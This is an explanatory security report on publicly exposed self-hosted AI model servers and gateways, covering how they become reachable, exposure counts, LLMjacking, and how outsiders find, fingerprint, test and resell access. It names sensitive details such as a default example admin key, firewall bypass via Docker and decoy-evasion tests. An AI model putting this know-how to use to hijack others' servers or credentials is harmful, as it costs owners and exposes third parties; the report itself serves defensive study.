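# Exposed AI model infrastructure and its unattributed use by third parties

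## What model infrastructure is and what it means for it to be exposed

Organisations that use AI models either rent them from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs the machines and bills for use, or run models themselves. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have made it practical to run a model on fairly ordinary hardware. Running a model requires software that accepts requests over a network. If people on the public internet can reach that software and no effective check stops them, the system is exposed, and outsiders can use it without the owner's permission. Such use is often "unattributed", meaning that no reliable record ties it to whoever ordered it. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and the internet-scanning company Censys, counted about 175,000 reachable machines running just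 one such program. Much of the evidence about exposure comes from companies that sell protection against it.

### The parts and what each one holds

The central part of model infrastructure is the model server, which loads a model into memory and answers requests. Two widely used model servers are Ollama, common on desktops and small office machines, and vLLM, built for heavier traffic. A model server holds only the model files, some settings and, while it works, the text of the current request. A company's documents and its list of users are normally stored elsewhere.

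Much of that material is stored in the chat interface, a ChatGPT-style web page that an organisation hosts for its own staff. One example, Open WebUI, can connect to local models through Ollama and to commercial models in the cloud. It keeps user accounts, past conversations and uploaded documents. A setup guide, selfhosted-sh's *Open WebUI*, shows an administrator entering a separate key for each connected provider. When someone asks about an uploaded document, the interface finds the relevant passages and adds them to the request, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

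A workflow builder, such as n8n or Langflow, lets staff connect a model to other services with little programming. For example, when an invoice arrives by email, a workflow can use the model to extract the amount and then save it to the accounts database. The builder needs logins for the mailbox and the database to do this. Many builders also run code that users type in.

Larger organisations may put an AI gateway between their applications and the model providers. The applications then need only one address, and the gateway holds the providers' keys, routes each request and tracks the cost. LiteLLM, a popular gateway, supports OpenAI, Anthropic and the model services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others, so one gateway may hold keys to several paid accounts. An MCP server similarly connects AI applications to tools. It offers them functions or data through the Model Context Protocol,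 a shared format for such connections, and it needs its own password or access token to look up a customer record or open a support ticket.

All of these parts run on a host, the physical or rented machine with its processors, files and place in the network. Developers commonly leave passwords on it in a plain-text settings file, and Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes intruders searching a decoy server for that file in every conceivable directory. A rented cloud machine can often fetch temporary credentials from its provider. The host may also have access to internal systems that can't be reached directly from the internet. Small teams often run several of these parts on one host, so there may be little separation between them.

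### One request, there and back

When an employee in a purchasing department asks an in-house application to summarise a supplier's contract, the application builds a request. The format in Ollama's *Generate a chat message* requires the name of a model and a list of messages. Each message has a role, which marks it as standing instructions, a user's question, an earlier reply from the model or the result of a tool. The application can also include tool definitions and settings such as how much randomness to allow.

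It then sends the request to an address and a port, the number that distinguishes one network service on a machine from the others. Which programs can connect depends first on the server's listening address, which determines the network interface on which it accepts connections. According to Ollama's *FAQ*, the default is 127.0.0.1, port 11434. Only programs on the same machine can reach that address, also called localhost. The purchasing application runs on a different machine, so someone has to make the server reachable from other machines, for instance by setting it to listen on all interfaces. Whether it can then be reached from the internet depends on the firewalls and routers in between.

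Authentication checks who is calling, usually through a secret key sent with the request. According to Red Hat's instructions for its version of vLLM, a request with a valid key returns the model's output, and a request with a missing or wrong key is refused. Ollama's local interface makes no such check. Some client programs require a key, so Ollama's documentation provides a dummy one with the comment "required but ignored". An administrator who sees a key in the application's settings could easily conclude that the server is protected. vLLM checks keys, but only on some of its paths. vLLM's *Security* lists others on the same port that run the model without a key, and it warns administrators not to rely on the key alone.

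Many organisations therefore add a reverse proxy, a separate program that receives outside requests and passes them to the server. The *Security Considerations* guidance for OpenVINO, another model server, recommends one for encrypting traffic and authorising users. A proxy does these things only if it is configured to. The sample configuration in Ollama's FAQ forwards every request without any checks, which is reasonable for a minimal example but risky for anyone who copies it onto a public machine. Anyone who can reach such a proxy can use the model server behind it, even though the server listens only on 127.0.0.1 and a scan of its own port would miss it.

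Once the request arrives, the server runs the model, a step called inference. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates the reply one token at a time. It returns the reply to the application with the model's name, the time, the number of tokens and how long the work took. Nothing in this format identifies a person. Ollama also accepts requests in the OpenAI and Anthropic formats, but it does not support the optional fields in which an application can name its user. The network connection reveals the address it came from, which a proxy can log, but that address may belong to an application or a rented machine and is weak evidence of who was using it.

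### Why each request carries everything

The employee now asks a follow-up question about the notice period. Most model interfaces are stateless, meaning the server keeps no record of the conversation between requests, so the application must resend the standing instructions, the earlier exchange and the tool definitions along with the new question. Anthropic describes its commercial interface as stateless by default, and Ollama supports only the "non-stateful" version of OpenAI's newer request format.

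Tool calling shows how much work is left to the client. In an example from Ollama's documentation, a program sends a model a question about the temperature in New York, along with the definition of a function that looks up temperatures. The model cannot run the function, so it outputs a structured request naming the function and the city. The client's own code runs the lookup, gets 22°C, and sends a second request containing the original question, the model's tool call and the result. The model then writes its answer, and the model server never contacts a weather service. An agent is software that repeats this loop, calling a model and carrying out the actions the model chooses, until the model stops requesting tools.

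Because each request repeats the instructions and earlier history, the total number of tokens grows quickly. An agent with 2,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions, whose history grows by 500 tokens a round, sends 2,000 + 19 × 500 = 11,500 tokens in its twentieth request. The twenty requests together carry 135,000 tokens, although the agent has produced and collected only about 10,000 tokens of new material. A metered service charges for those tokens, even if discounts for repeated text reduce the bill, but an outsider using someone else's open server pays nothing. Ollama's FAQ gives a default working limit of 4,096 tokens, which this agent would pass on its sixth request, but the client can ask for a larger limit in the request itself.

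Some services keep state between requests. Anthropic has a trial feature that stores a conversation on its side and lets it expire five minutes after the last request. LM Studio's *Responses* documents a self-hosted server that lets a client continue from an earlier reply by citing its identifier. Even then, the client may have to resend its instructions. According to OpenAI's *Compact a response*, instructions given with an earlier response in OpenAI's interface do not carry over to the next one.

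Because the servers are stateless, the client holds the whole task, and an outsider can send one step to one open server and the next step to another, provided both run a capable enough model. Statelessness can also reveal what an outsider is doing. Clark reports in *LLMjacking evolved* (2026) that researchers at the cloud security company Sysdig recovered the full design of an attack tool because it sent its complete instructions to an open server with every request.

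### Model output, commands and credentials

What an outsider gains depends on which part of the system is open and what that part can do.

The easiest thing for an outsider to get is model output. They need only a server that answers their requests with text, code or a tool call. They might use it to translate a document or to write a batch of phishing emails. The owner pays for the electricity and hardware, and loses capacity that staff might have wanted.

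An outsider who can run commands on the host gains much more access, because commands can reach the machine's files and processors and the network behind it. A model server that only generates text does not allow this, so the outsider needs either a flaw that permits remote code execution or a feature designed to run code. vLLM, for example, can connect to a code interpreter that executes Python written by the model. According to vLLM's guide, this feature is off by default and the code runs inside a container, a partly isolated environment, but the container may be able to reach the host's network unless the administrator blocks it.

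An outsider can also make the system use its stored credentials, without running a command or seeing a key. A request to an open gateway spends the owner's money at a commercial provider. A call to an open MCP server may read the owner's database. Once an owner has signed in to Ollama's cloud service, Ollama automatically authenticates cloud requests, including those that arrive through the local interface. If that interface is open to the internet, a stranger's request would presumably go out under the owner's account.

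Published accounts do not always distinguish between a model that can output a tool call and a system that can execute it. Nearly half of the machines in the SentinelLABS study advertised tool calling. SentinelLABS describes these machines as able to execute code and interact with external systems, and ranks this as the most severe risk in the population. Ollama's documentation does not support that description for the model server alone. The advertised capability means that the model can output a tool call. If an outsider sends the request, the outsider's software receives the call and executes it on the outsider's machine. The danger SentinelLABS describes exists where something on the owner's side executes the calls, such as an agent, a workflow builder or a model server connected to its own tools. The capability label does not show how many of the machines are set up this way.

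One gain can lead to another, since someone who can run commands on a host can usually read the credentials stored there, and a stolen credential may give access to a second machine. The scheme does not cover sabotage, which harms the owner even if the outsider gains nothing. According to vLLM's guide, a caller with no key may be able to pause the server or even change the model's weights.

### From stolen keys to a supply-chain exposure

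Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking (LLM stands for large language model) in May 2024, at first for attacks that had little to do with self-hosted models. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes intruders who broke into a system through a known flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, and stole cloud credentials from it. They had a script that could test keys for ten AI services. Traces of proxy software that pools many accounts behind one address suggested they planned to sell access.

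The post became known for its estimate that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day. That was a calculated maximum, and no victim is reported to have received such a bill. At Amazon's quota of 500,000 tokens a minute and an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens, the cost is $8 a minute in each region, or $46,080 a day across four regions. In this original version, the harm to the victim was the bill, which was also a sign of the intrusion. The cloud provider logged the account and source address for each call. It recorded the text of requests only if the customer had turned that setting on, and the intruders checked whether it was on.

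The meaning of "LLMjacking" soon widened. By September 2024 Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* defined it as an attacker gaining illegal access to a language model, most often with stolen credentials. The report also listed the weaponisation of a company's models as a harm, but did not discuss it further. In 2026 Kaspersky used the word mainly for the hijacking of private AI servers, which attackers may be able to use without stealing a key.

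By June 2026 weaponisation had become Sysdig's main subject. Writing about the attack tool that ran on an open Ollama server, Clark called such servers a "free, unattributed execution engine for offensive tooling" and an "AI-supply-chain exposure rather than merely a billing risk". The post does not define the second phrase, which departs from common usage. In a supply-chain attack, someone normally tampers with a component before the buyer installs it, so the harm passes from supplier to customer. An open model server can be misused without any tampering. Its owner unknowingly becomes a supplier when software installed to summarise contracts, for example, becomes part of a stranger's operation. Badly configured mail servers played the same role for spammers in the 1990s. As with spam, the owner's loss is a poor measure of the problem, because the people who receive the phishing emails may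 have no connection with the owner.

The same servers also carry a supply-chain risk, because a flaw in a component they share could affect many owners at once. SentinelLABS found that Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families however it counted, and that 48% of machines used the same compression format.

The term "execution engine" could also mislead. The server in Clark's account ran only inference, so the outsider obtained only model output from it. The model chose the steps, and the outsider's own software carried them out against practice targets on private networks. The work left some traces. Because Sysdig could see the requests reaching the server, it had the source addresses and could link four sessions to the same tool. Clark writes that an ordinary owner would see raised processor use and an open port.

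## How servers become reachable and how many there are

A model server usually becomes exposed when its owner changes a setting so that another computer, such as a colleague's laptop, or another application can connect to it. The change lets everyone else connect too. Researchers' counts of open servers running Ollama alone range from about 1,100 to 175,000, mostly because they counted in different ways.

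### Is Ollama open by default?

Sources disagree on whether Ollama exposes its interface publicly by default. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) states that it does, while SentinelLABS writes that by default it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on.

SentinelLABS is right about ordinary installations, where Ollama listens by default on the local-only address 127.0.0.1. Ollama documents how to change this on macOS, Linux and Windows with the OLLAMA_HOST setting. Digital Citizen's *How to Expose Ollama to the Network on Windows* describes the same default for the Windows desktop version. To expose Ollama on a Linux server, where it runs as a background service, the administrator has to add a line that sets OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0, which makes it listen on every network interface on the machine.

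Docker, the most common container software, gives each container its own private network, and a program inside can't be reached from elsewhere until someone "publishes" its port. Ollama's own Docker example publishes the port, and Docker makes published ports reachable from outside the host unless configured otherwise (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*). An administrator who copies the example onto a rented machine with a public address can therefore end up with an open server without changing OLLAMA_HOST. Ollama's desktop and server versions are not public by default, but a container started with the documented command almost is.

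The host's firewall may not protect the server. Many Linux administrators block ports with ufw, but Docker routes container traffic around ufw's rules. An administrator can block port 11434, see the rule listed as active, and still have an open server. Cornelißen recommends publishing the port only on 127.0.0.1. In Docker versions before 28.0.0, other machines on the same local network segment could still reach a port published this way.

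### Other ways to open a server

Setup instructions for other products often include changing the listening address. TrustGraph, an application that can use Ollama, tells users to set OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0 on the machine that runs the models and says the machine will probably need a new firewall rule. These instructions are for a local network, where a router normally stands between the machine and the internet. On a rented server with a public address, the same two steps could expose Ollama to the whole internet. For a machine with both public and private network interfaces, the hosting company centron suggests listening only on the private address.

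A product's setup can also create a weakness that no port scan would find. According to The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), one way of installing NVIDIA's NemoClaw on Windows leaves Ollama's interface reachable by a hostile web page through the owner's browser.

Cloud providers often run a further firewall with rules that the customer sets, though some apply none until the customer sets one up. Someone testing a new server may open a port to all addresses because looking up the office's address takes longer, and then forget to close it. Tunneling services such as ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel avoid the firewall. They give a program on a private machine a public web address, and the owner doesn't have to open an incoming port because the connection starts from inside the network. Ollama's documentation has a one-line example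 for each service, and neither adds a login.

### Missing keys and example keys

Whether a stranger can use a reachable server depends on its authentication, which differs among widely used programs. Ollama's local API has no authentication option. vLLM can require an API key, but only for some paths. Open WebUI requires users to sign in unless the owner turns that off.

The LiteLLM gateway uses a "master key" that identifies the administrator and turns on authentication. In releases older than 1.82.0-stable, if the owner had set no such key, LiteLLM treated every request as coming from the administrator. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the cloud security company Wiz found 3,074 gateways through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and tried the example key from LiteLLM's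 setup guide on them. The key worked on 294, or 9.6%. Of those, 191 had no master key set, so any value would have worked, and the other 103 still used the example key.

In September the guide still showed the example key, with a comment below it telling operators to replace it with a long random value. LiteLLM's security policy doesn't count attacks that depend on a missing master key as vulnerabilities. Judging by the 103 owners, a comment seems to be a weak safeguard. Software that generated a random key during installation would have protected them even if they had read nothing.

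Other AI applications have similar problems to LiteLLM. In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr examined several for the security company Intruder and found fixed passwords in sample configuration files, as well as projects that automatically log anyone who opens a fresh installation into an account with full control. Marr doesn't say which projects had which fault, so the review can't show how common each one is.

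Ollama's users have asked for a built-in login since October 2023, according to *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* by LeakIX, a service that scans the internet for open systems. In September 2024 a contributor submitted working code for a password check. Ollama's founder rejected it and recommended a proxy, saying that server owners need many different kinds of login and that existing proxy software already provides them. LeakIX calls the decision negligent and compares Ollama with the databases Redis and MongoDB, whose makers tightened their defaults only after intruders had attacked thousands of open installations. In January 2017 attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms.

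The comparison with Redis and MongoDB is only partly fair. By LeakIX's own account, both were open by default because they listened on every interface, whereas a default installation of Ollama is not open. LeakIX also takes its 12,269 open servers as proof that nobody follows the advice to add a proxy, but that count excludes servers behind a proxy with a login, so it can't show how many owners follow the advice. LeakIX's criticism that Ollama gives no warning when an administrator switches to 0.0.0.0 is more convincing, because that is when a warning would be most useful.

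### Counting Ollama servers

The largest count, 175,108, is cumulative. It includes every host on which SentinelLABS and Censys saw Ollama during 293 days of scanning in 2025, whether the host was online for one afternoon or for months.

In the study, hosts seen more than 100 times made up 13% of the total, or about 22,800 machines, but accounted for nearly 76% of the 7.23 million sightings, an average of about 240 each. Another 36%, about 63,000 hosts, appeared exactly once. The remaining half averaged about 19 sightings each. SentinelLABS also identified 5,000 capable hosts that were up 87% of the time on average. The roughly 150,000 hosts seen 100 times or fewer are of little use to an outsider who wants a server that will still be reachable the next day.

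Many of the hosts seen only once may have been the same machines under new addresses. Internet providers often change a home customer's address, and by one classification 56% of the hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home connections. A machine whose address changed every week would have been counted about 42 times. The study doesn't estimate how often machines were counted more than once.

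Dividing 7.23 million sightings by 293 days gives a more informative figure of about 24,700 a day. If the scanners saw each reachable host about once a day, which is not stated in the study, roughly that many were online at a time. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports a similar number from an independent snapshot, with Ollama found on 21,100 hosts on a single day in September 2025.

They then discarded half of these as probable decoys. More than half of the hosts were in one of Amazon's networks, and over 70% of the Amazon hosts offered 49 or more different services. A real machine rarely runs that many, and no host at Hetzner, the next largest provider, had more than 26. Removing every host with more than 45 services left about 10,600. This filter is crude and would miss a decoy that imitates only one product, like the 14 that *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard,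 2026) describes. SentinelLABS doesn't mention removing decoys from its count. Since people build decoys to stay online, any that remain are probably concentrated in the persistent group.

Decoys can greatly inflate a count. Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM instances in February and more than 85,000 when it repeated the search in August 2026. It concluded that most of these were decoys or test systems. The Hacker News notes that this leaves no usable current figure for LiteLLM.

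The choice of ports matters less, but scanning only Ollama's default port, 11434, would still miss roughly a fifth to a quarter of the servers. Censys scans all 65,535 ports and found over a quarter of its Ollama servers on other ports. Some were on ordinary web ports and others on apparently random ones, perhaps because the owner hoped nobody would look there. In May 2026, longform.social (2026) put the share on the default port at 79.8%.

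The higher count by Hou and colleagues is harder to explain. In April 2025 they searched FOFA, a Chinese search engine for internet-connected systems, for the page titles, ports and response headers typical of 15 programs. They found 320,102 services, of which 155,423 were Ollama. The Ollama figure is about seven times what Censys saw on one day five months later, before it removed decoys. Old entries for machines that had gone offline can't account for most of the gap, because the researchers tested a sample of 384 Ollama entries and 80% responded.

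Duplicates are one likely cause, since the study counted services and a single machine can appear many times. In one case, 6,206 entries under a restaurant-like domain name led to just two addresses. Decoys are another likely cause, since Amazon hosted 88,257 of the 320,102 services, more than any other company. Three quarters of the sampled Ollama services listed their models, but only 2% gave their version number, although an ordinary Ollama server supplies both to anyone who asks. Hou and colleagues suggest that owners had locked down the version function. It seems at least as likely that many of the systems were decoys that imitated only the popular functions, or that the test missed some answers.

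### Is the number growing?

In September 2025, Cisco's security research group, Talos, found just over 1,100 Ollama servers through Shodan, most of them within ten minutes (Tailscale, *Finding 1,000 exposed AI servers took researchers 10 minutes*, 2025). Seven months later, insecurestack ran the same query and found more than 25,000, a 22-fold increase (*EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, 2026). insecurestack acknowledges that Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama but argues that this can't explain the whole increase.

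It probably explains most of it. Censys found 21,100 hosts in the same month that Cisco found 1,100, so the Cisco figure was far too low to begin with. Measured against the Censys figure, 25,000 is an increase of about a fifth, and even that compares two different scanners. The counts in order of date show no clear trend:

| When | Source | Method | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Hou and colleagues | Entries in FOFA | 155,423 |
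| 293 days in 2025 | SentinelLABS | Every host seen in the period | 175,108 |
| September 2025 | Tailscale, on Cisco's search | Shodan search | About 1,100 |
| September 2025 | Censys | One day, all ports, probable decoys removed | 10,600 |
| February 2026 | LeakIX | Continuous scan, servers without a login | 12,269 |
| April 2026 | insecurestack | Shodan search | Over 25,000 |
| May 2026 | longform.social | Shodan and Censys compared | 25,000–30,000 |
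| November 2026 | Cornelißen, on Rapid7's scan | Open servers, no prompts sent | 7,675 |

The last figure, from the security company Rapid7, does not show that owners have been closing their servers. In Germany, for example, insecurestack counted 3,550 servers in April and Rapid7 counted 1,306 in November. The number could have fallen that much in seven months, but Rapid7 would also have counted fewer servers if it had used a stricter test of what counts as open.

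Censys provides better evidence of growth, having counted a wider set of AI products twice. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys found nearly 268,000 internet-facing systems running 44 AI products in July 2026, up from about 164,000 in October 2025. An earlier preview (Censys, 2026) gave 294,000 addresses and 43 products, up from about 183,000 addresses. The growth rate seems more reliable than either total, because the totals differ but the growth is almost the same, at 63% and 61% respectively.

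Most of those systems are not model servers. Over 60% are either instances of the workflow builder n8n (nearly 114,000) or control panels for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their personal accounts (54,000). Two products that hold credentials for other services grew especially fast in the nine months covered by the preview. The number of LiteLLM systems nearly doubled, and the number of Langflow systems grew by 169%. Some of the added LiteLLM systems may be decoys, given what Wiz found in August.

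Counts of MCP servers are newer. Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026) reports a finding from May that 12,520 servers, on 8,758 addresses, accepted connections without credentials. According to Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*, the researchers requested each server's list of tools but did not run any of them. The result therefore doesn't show whether each advertised tool would have worked for a stranger.

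### Reachable and usable

A program can be reachable from the internet and still require a login. In May 2026 longform.social put the number of Open WebUI pages on the public internet at roughly 63,000, based on their titles. Marr checked more than 12,000 of them and found only 24 without a login, about one in 500. Hou and colleagues got a response without credentials from 2 of 381 Open WebUI servers. Nearly all of the 63,000 are probably working sign-in pages, although a flaw in the software could still put them at risk.

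Many reachable Ollama servers don't respond to prompts. Censys sent two harmless questions to every model listed on the 10,600 servers it found, and about 1,500 servers, or 15%, answered at least one. Cisco reported usable models on about 20% of the servers it found. Marr sent the word "Hello" to just over 5,200 servers that listed a model, and 1,652 answered, nearly a third. A server that doesn't answer is not necessarily protected. It may have too little memory for the model it lists, or take so long to load the model that the researcher's program times out. Some servers have no model installed, but anyone who can reach an Ollama server can download one onto it.

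Cisco's result, given as 18%, and Marr's 31% come from samples too different to support Marr's reading that things are getting worse. Marr found servers by searching public records of security certificates for names that begin with "ai" or "llm", among others. Someone who has given a server a name and a certificate has probably set it up for regular use, so one would expect a higher share of working models in Marr's sample.

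Insecurestack sampled 254 servers in EU countries at various times of day and night and found that 8% to 12% had a model loaded in memory. Ollama unloads a model after five minutes without a request unless someone changes that setting, so a loaded model usually means that somebody used the server within the last few minutes. The method can't show whether that was the owner or a stranger.

The broadest recent claim about missing logins comes from Mysterium VPN. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company's researchers found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate. Such a gate rejects requests without valid credentials before any page appears. An application that displays its own sign-in page, as Open WebUI does, might not count as having one, so the other 98% were not necessarily open to use.

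The evidence suggests that roughly 10,000 to 25,000 Ollama servers are reachable on a given day, depending on how many are decoys. Perhaps 15% to 30% of them would answer a stranger's first request. That leaves a few thousand working servers, far fewer than 175,000 but enough for someone who needs only a few.

### Where they are and what they run

LeakIX writes that its 12,269 servers "aren't hobbyist setups on home networks" and points to the cloud companies that host them. The four largest networks, Amazon, Hetzner, OVH and Contabo, hold about 4,100 of the servers, a third of the total, so many of the others could still be home machines. When SentinelLABS grouped networks into broad tiers, home and telecom networks held 32% of its hosts and the largest cloud companies held another 32%. The home machines tended to have more models installed but ran them less often, while servers at small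 cloud providers stayed up longest. A long study will therefore pick up more home machines than a single day's scan.

Certain hosting companies may appear so often partly because they publish guides to running a model on a rented server. Censys and insecurestack both mention these guides, and insecurestack says most of them lack the security advice they should include.

The models are mostly small. In the SentinelLABS study, the leading families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of hosts. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and storing each one with less precision makes the model smaller. In 72% of cases, the owners used versions with about 4 bits per parameter. At that precision, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 to 5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary graphics card. Censys measured the models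 that were running and found similar sizes, with 40% between 2 and 5 gigabytes and 87% under 10. About 1% were over 50 gigabytes, which requires expensive hardware.

A typical host in the SentinelLABS study had two or three models, but 1.46% had 20 or more. The most common models in insecurestack's European sample were even smaller, led by a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters and by SmolLM2, which has only 135 million and is too small for most serious work.

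A server's model list doesn't reliably show what the owner chose or what the hardware can run. Rapid7 found signs of outside access in the model lists of 55% of the servers it studied, so strangers had probably added some of the entries. On 1,190 servers it found names such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which are commercial models that nobody can download. Cornelißen suggests these were small models that someone had renamed. The lists can also understate what a server offers. On 79% of the servers, Rapid7 found at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud and so doesn't depend on the size of the local graphics card. Such a model works only if the owner has signed in, and because Rapid7 sent no prompts, it could not tell how many owners had.

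## How outsiders find, test and resell access to open models

To use someone else's model, an outsider has to find a server, check that a real model answers and see which models it offers. They can then use it themselves or pass the access on to others. Honeypots, decoy systems that record what visitors do, have captured the early steps many times. There is less evidence about resale, and most of it concerns stolen cloud accounts.

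### Finding and testing a server

Anyone can easily find a server by searching Shodan or similar services. Kaspersky summarises an experiment from April 2026 in which an investigator made a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, look like a powerful AI server. Shodan found it within three hours, and an hour later visitors began sending requests, apparently to find out what it could do. The AI security company Pillar Security saw a similar delay at its own decoy. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports that one operation's tests followed public scanning by two to eight hours on average. Even a server exposed for a single afternoon could therefore receive visitors.

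Most reachable Ollama servers don't answer prompts, so outsiders have to test each one. Zenity Labs, the research arm of an AI security company, ran decoys imitating Ollama, LiteLLM and two other products from late February to early June 2026. Its *Scanning for AI* reports about 60,000 requests, from 235 addresses, that checked whether the server was responding. Most were greetings such as "hi" or "ping". Another 31,000 requests, from about 1,000 addresses, read the list of installed models. Only 446 requests asked a model to identify itself. About four times as many addresses read the list as checked for a response, perhaps because many scanners, including those of legitimate researchers, avoid running other people's models.

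Two machines sent nearly three quarters of the 60,000 checks Zenity Labs counted, if that total includes their requests. One sent "hi" to each of eight models 2,619 times, or about 21,000 requests. The other sent about 23,000 requests to 31 models on a LiteLLM decoy while trying 40 different keys, including the example key from LiteLLM's setup guide.

Zenity Labs concedes that security researchers and bug hunters use the same methods, but it takes the volume as a sign of a malicious campaign. It adds that security companies had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. Neither argument is strong, because two machines can produce most of the volume and security companies can flag an address simply for scanning.

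A model's listed name does not reliably show which model is running, so some visitors ask a question that different models answer differently. In January 2026 Didier Stevens, a volunteer at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, found many requests in logs from decoy systems asking how many states the United States has. Bob Rudis of GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, said in IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) that early models had trouble with the question and that the way a model handles it helps to tell one from another. Stevens wrote in *How many states are there in the United States?* (2026) that the visitors want open models "not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them".

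The tests also help outsiders avoid decoys. The Raspberry Pi in the April experiment used a script to pick the closest match from 500 saved answers by a real model, instead of running a model itself. One program that connected to it, LLM-Scanner, ran from seven cloud providers in eight countries. By the third week, LLM-Scanner's operators had added simple abstract questions to distinguish a live model from canned replies.

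### What the decoys counted

Security companies usually count this activity in "attack sessions", a term that makes it sound more serious than it is. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 sessions on the company's Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of these (88%) in eleven days from 28 December.

A session in GreyNoise's data seems to be roughly one request, often just the word "hi". GreyNoise doesn't define the term, but it also calls the 80,469 sessions "enumeration requests". The five most common prompts, one of which was empty, appeared 88,570 times in all, which is close to the number of sessions. Two machines each sending two or three requests a minute would reach that total in eleven days.

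Those two machines tried at least 73 model names, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which nobody can install on an Ollama server. GreyNoise concludes that their operator was looking for badly configured proxies that would forward requests to someone's paid account. It calls the operator a professional because both addresses had a history of exploiting known software flaws, more than 200 in all. That seems reasonable, although if the addresses were rented, someone else may have carried out the earlier attacks.

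The remaining 10,900 or so sessions include a different campaign, in which visitors tried to trick servers into connecting to a machine the visitors controlled. GreyNoise thinks these visitors were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, so its total of "attack sessions" includes some that it doesn't consider criminal.

Pillar's figure of 35,000 sessions is harder to interpret. Cohen and Fogel don't define a session either, and their average of 972 attacks a day doesn't quite match the total, which works out to 875 sessions a day over the 40 days of the study. The total also mixes several groups. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a campaign looking for MCP servers. Cohen and Fogel treat that campaign as a separate threat with no confirmed connection to the reselling operation, and they don't say how many of the 35,000 sessions belong to the reseller.

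The GreyNoise and Pillar counts also overlap. One of GreyNoise's two busy addresses, with 30,514 sessions, is the address that Pillar links to the reseller, so adding the two totals would count some activity twice. The overlap helps confirm that the machine was testing servers widely and had not singled out Pillar's decoy.

HoneyLabs' *What scanners are actually trying against AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that similar probing continued in the spring, with 3,861 requests between 5 and 27 May from the same Dutch hosting company's network, all looking for proxies to Anthropic's models. These requests may have come from a different customer of that company. From March onwards, HoneyLabs also saw 50 to 80 different addresses a week on Ollama's usual port, which suggests a fairly small number of regular scanners.

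The April experiment gives the best idea of how many visitors go beyond testing. The decoy received more than 113,000 requests in a month from thousands of addresses. About 26,000 of the requests (23%) were aimed at AI services, and the rest were the kind of scanning that any public server attracts. In the final week, the investigator counted 175 active attempts to hijack the model, or about 3% of that week's AI requests if AI traffic was steady throughout the month.

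Some visitors had ordinary tasks, such as analysing technical documentation for a microprocessor or writing an erotic novel. Others tried to organise social media posts about new software vulnerabilities or to reach Anthropic's models through the server. The investigator saw no attempts to run commands on the machine. Kaspersky finds this surprising and thinks the logging may have gaps.

The decoy probably attracted more attempts than an ordinary office server with a small Llama model would, because it advertised a 30-billion-parameter coding model with its safety training removed, several document databases and an MCP tool offering credentials. But its 500 canned answers couldn't support much real work, so some visitors who would otherwise have stayed probably left.

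### The evidence for resale

Rudis thinks a list of working models would be valuable to brokers who sell access. Cohen and Fogel say they have found such a business, a website billed as "The Unified LLM API Gateway" that offers models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the usual price. It advertises on Discord and Telegram and accepts PayPal and cryptocurrency. They say its operators find open servers through public scans, test them and sell access to the ones that work.

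Cohen and Fogel link the testing to the shop because the machine that tested Pillar's decoy has an IP address in the same block of 256 as the shop's hosting. They also cite an administration page that displays the operator's alias, and nameservers and email settings that the shop shares with another online service. These details help identify who runs the shop, but they don't connect it to the testing.

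Neighbouring addresses suggest a connection, but a hosting company can rent them to unrelated customers. Pillar calls this company "bulletproof", meaning it tolerates abuse, so other people who scan for open servers would have good reason to use it too. The timing suggests that the tester follows public scan results or runs its own scans, but doesn't show who buys the access. The tester and the shop are probably connected, but it remains unproven whether the shop's customers ever used an open Ollama server. A request bought from the shop that then arrived at an open server would have proved this, but the evidence Pillar lists doesn't include one.

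A later decoy offers more direct evidence that people share open servers with others. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) summarises an August 2026 report from the SANS Internet Storm Center. Someone found the decoy, relabelled it with the names of sought-after models and added it to directories that offer developers "free" models. A real coding agent then connected to it and sent its conversation history and lists of files and of the tools it could run on the developer's machine. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* gives the same outline and notes that the decoy triggered none of those tools.

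Each request carries the whole task, so anyone using a redistributed server is trusting a stranger with their work. Security Arsenal's title goes too far. The decoy was harmless, and a single session shows what a malicious operator could collect but is not evidence that any are collecting it or that anyone paid for the access.

Most of the known resale market uses commercial accounts. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes "transfer stations" that sell credits for several companies' models at a fraction of the retail price. Many advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. A large share of them use one of a few open-source proxy programs. Each proxy draws on a pool of real credentials, bills each customer and routes each request.

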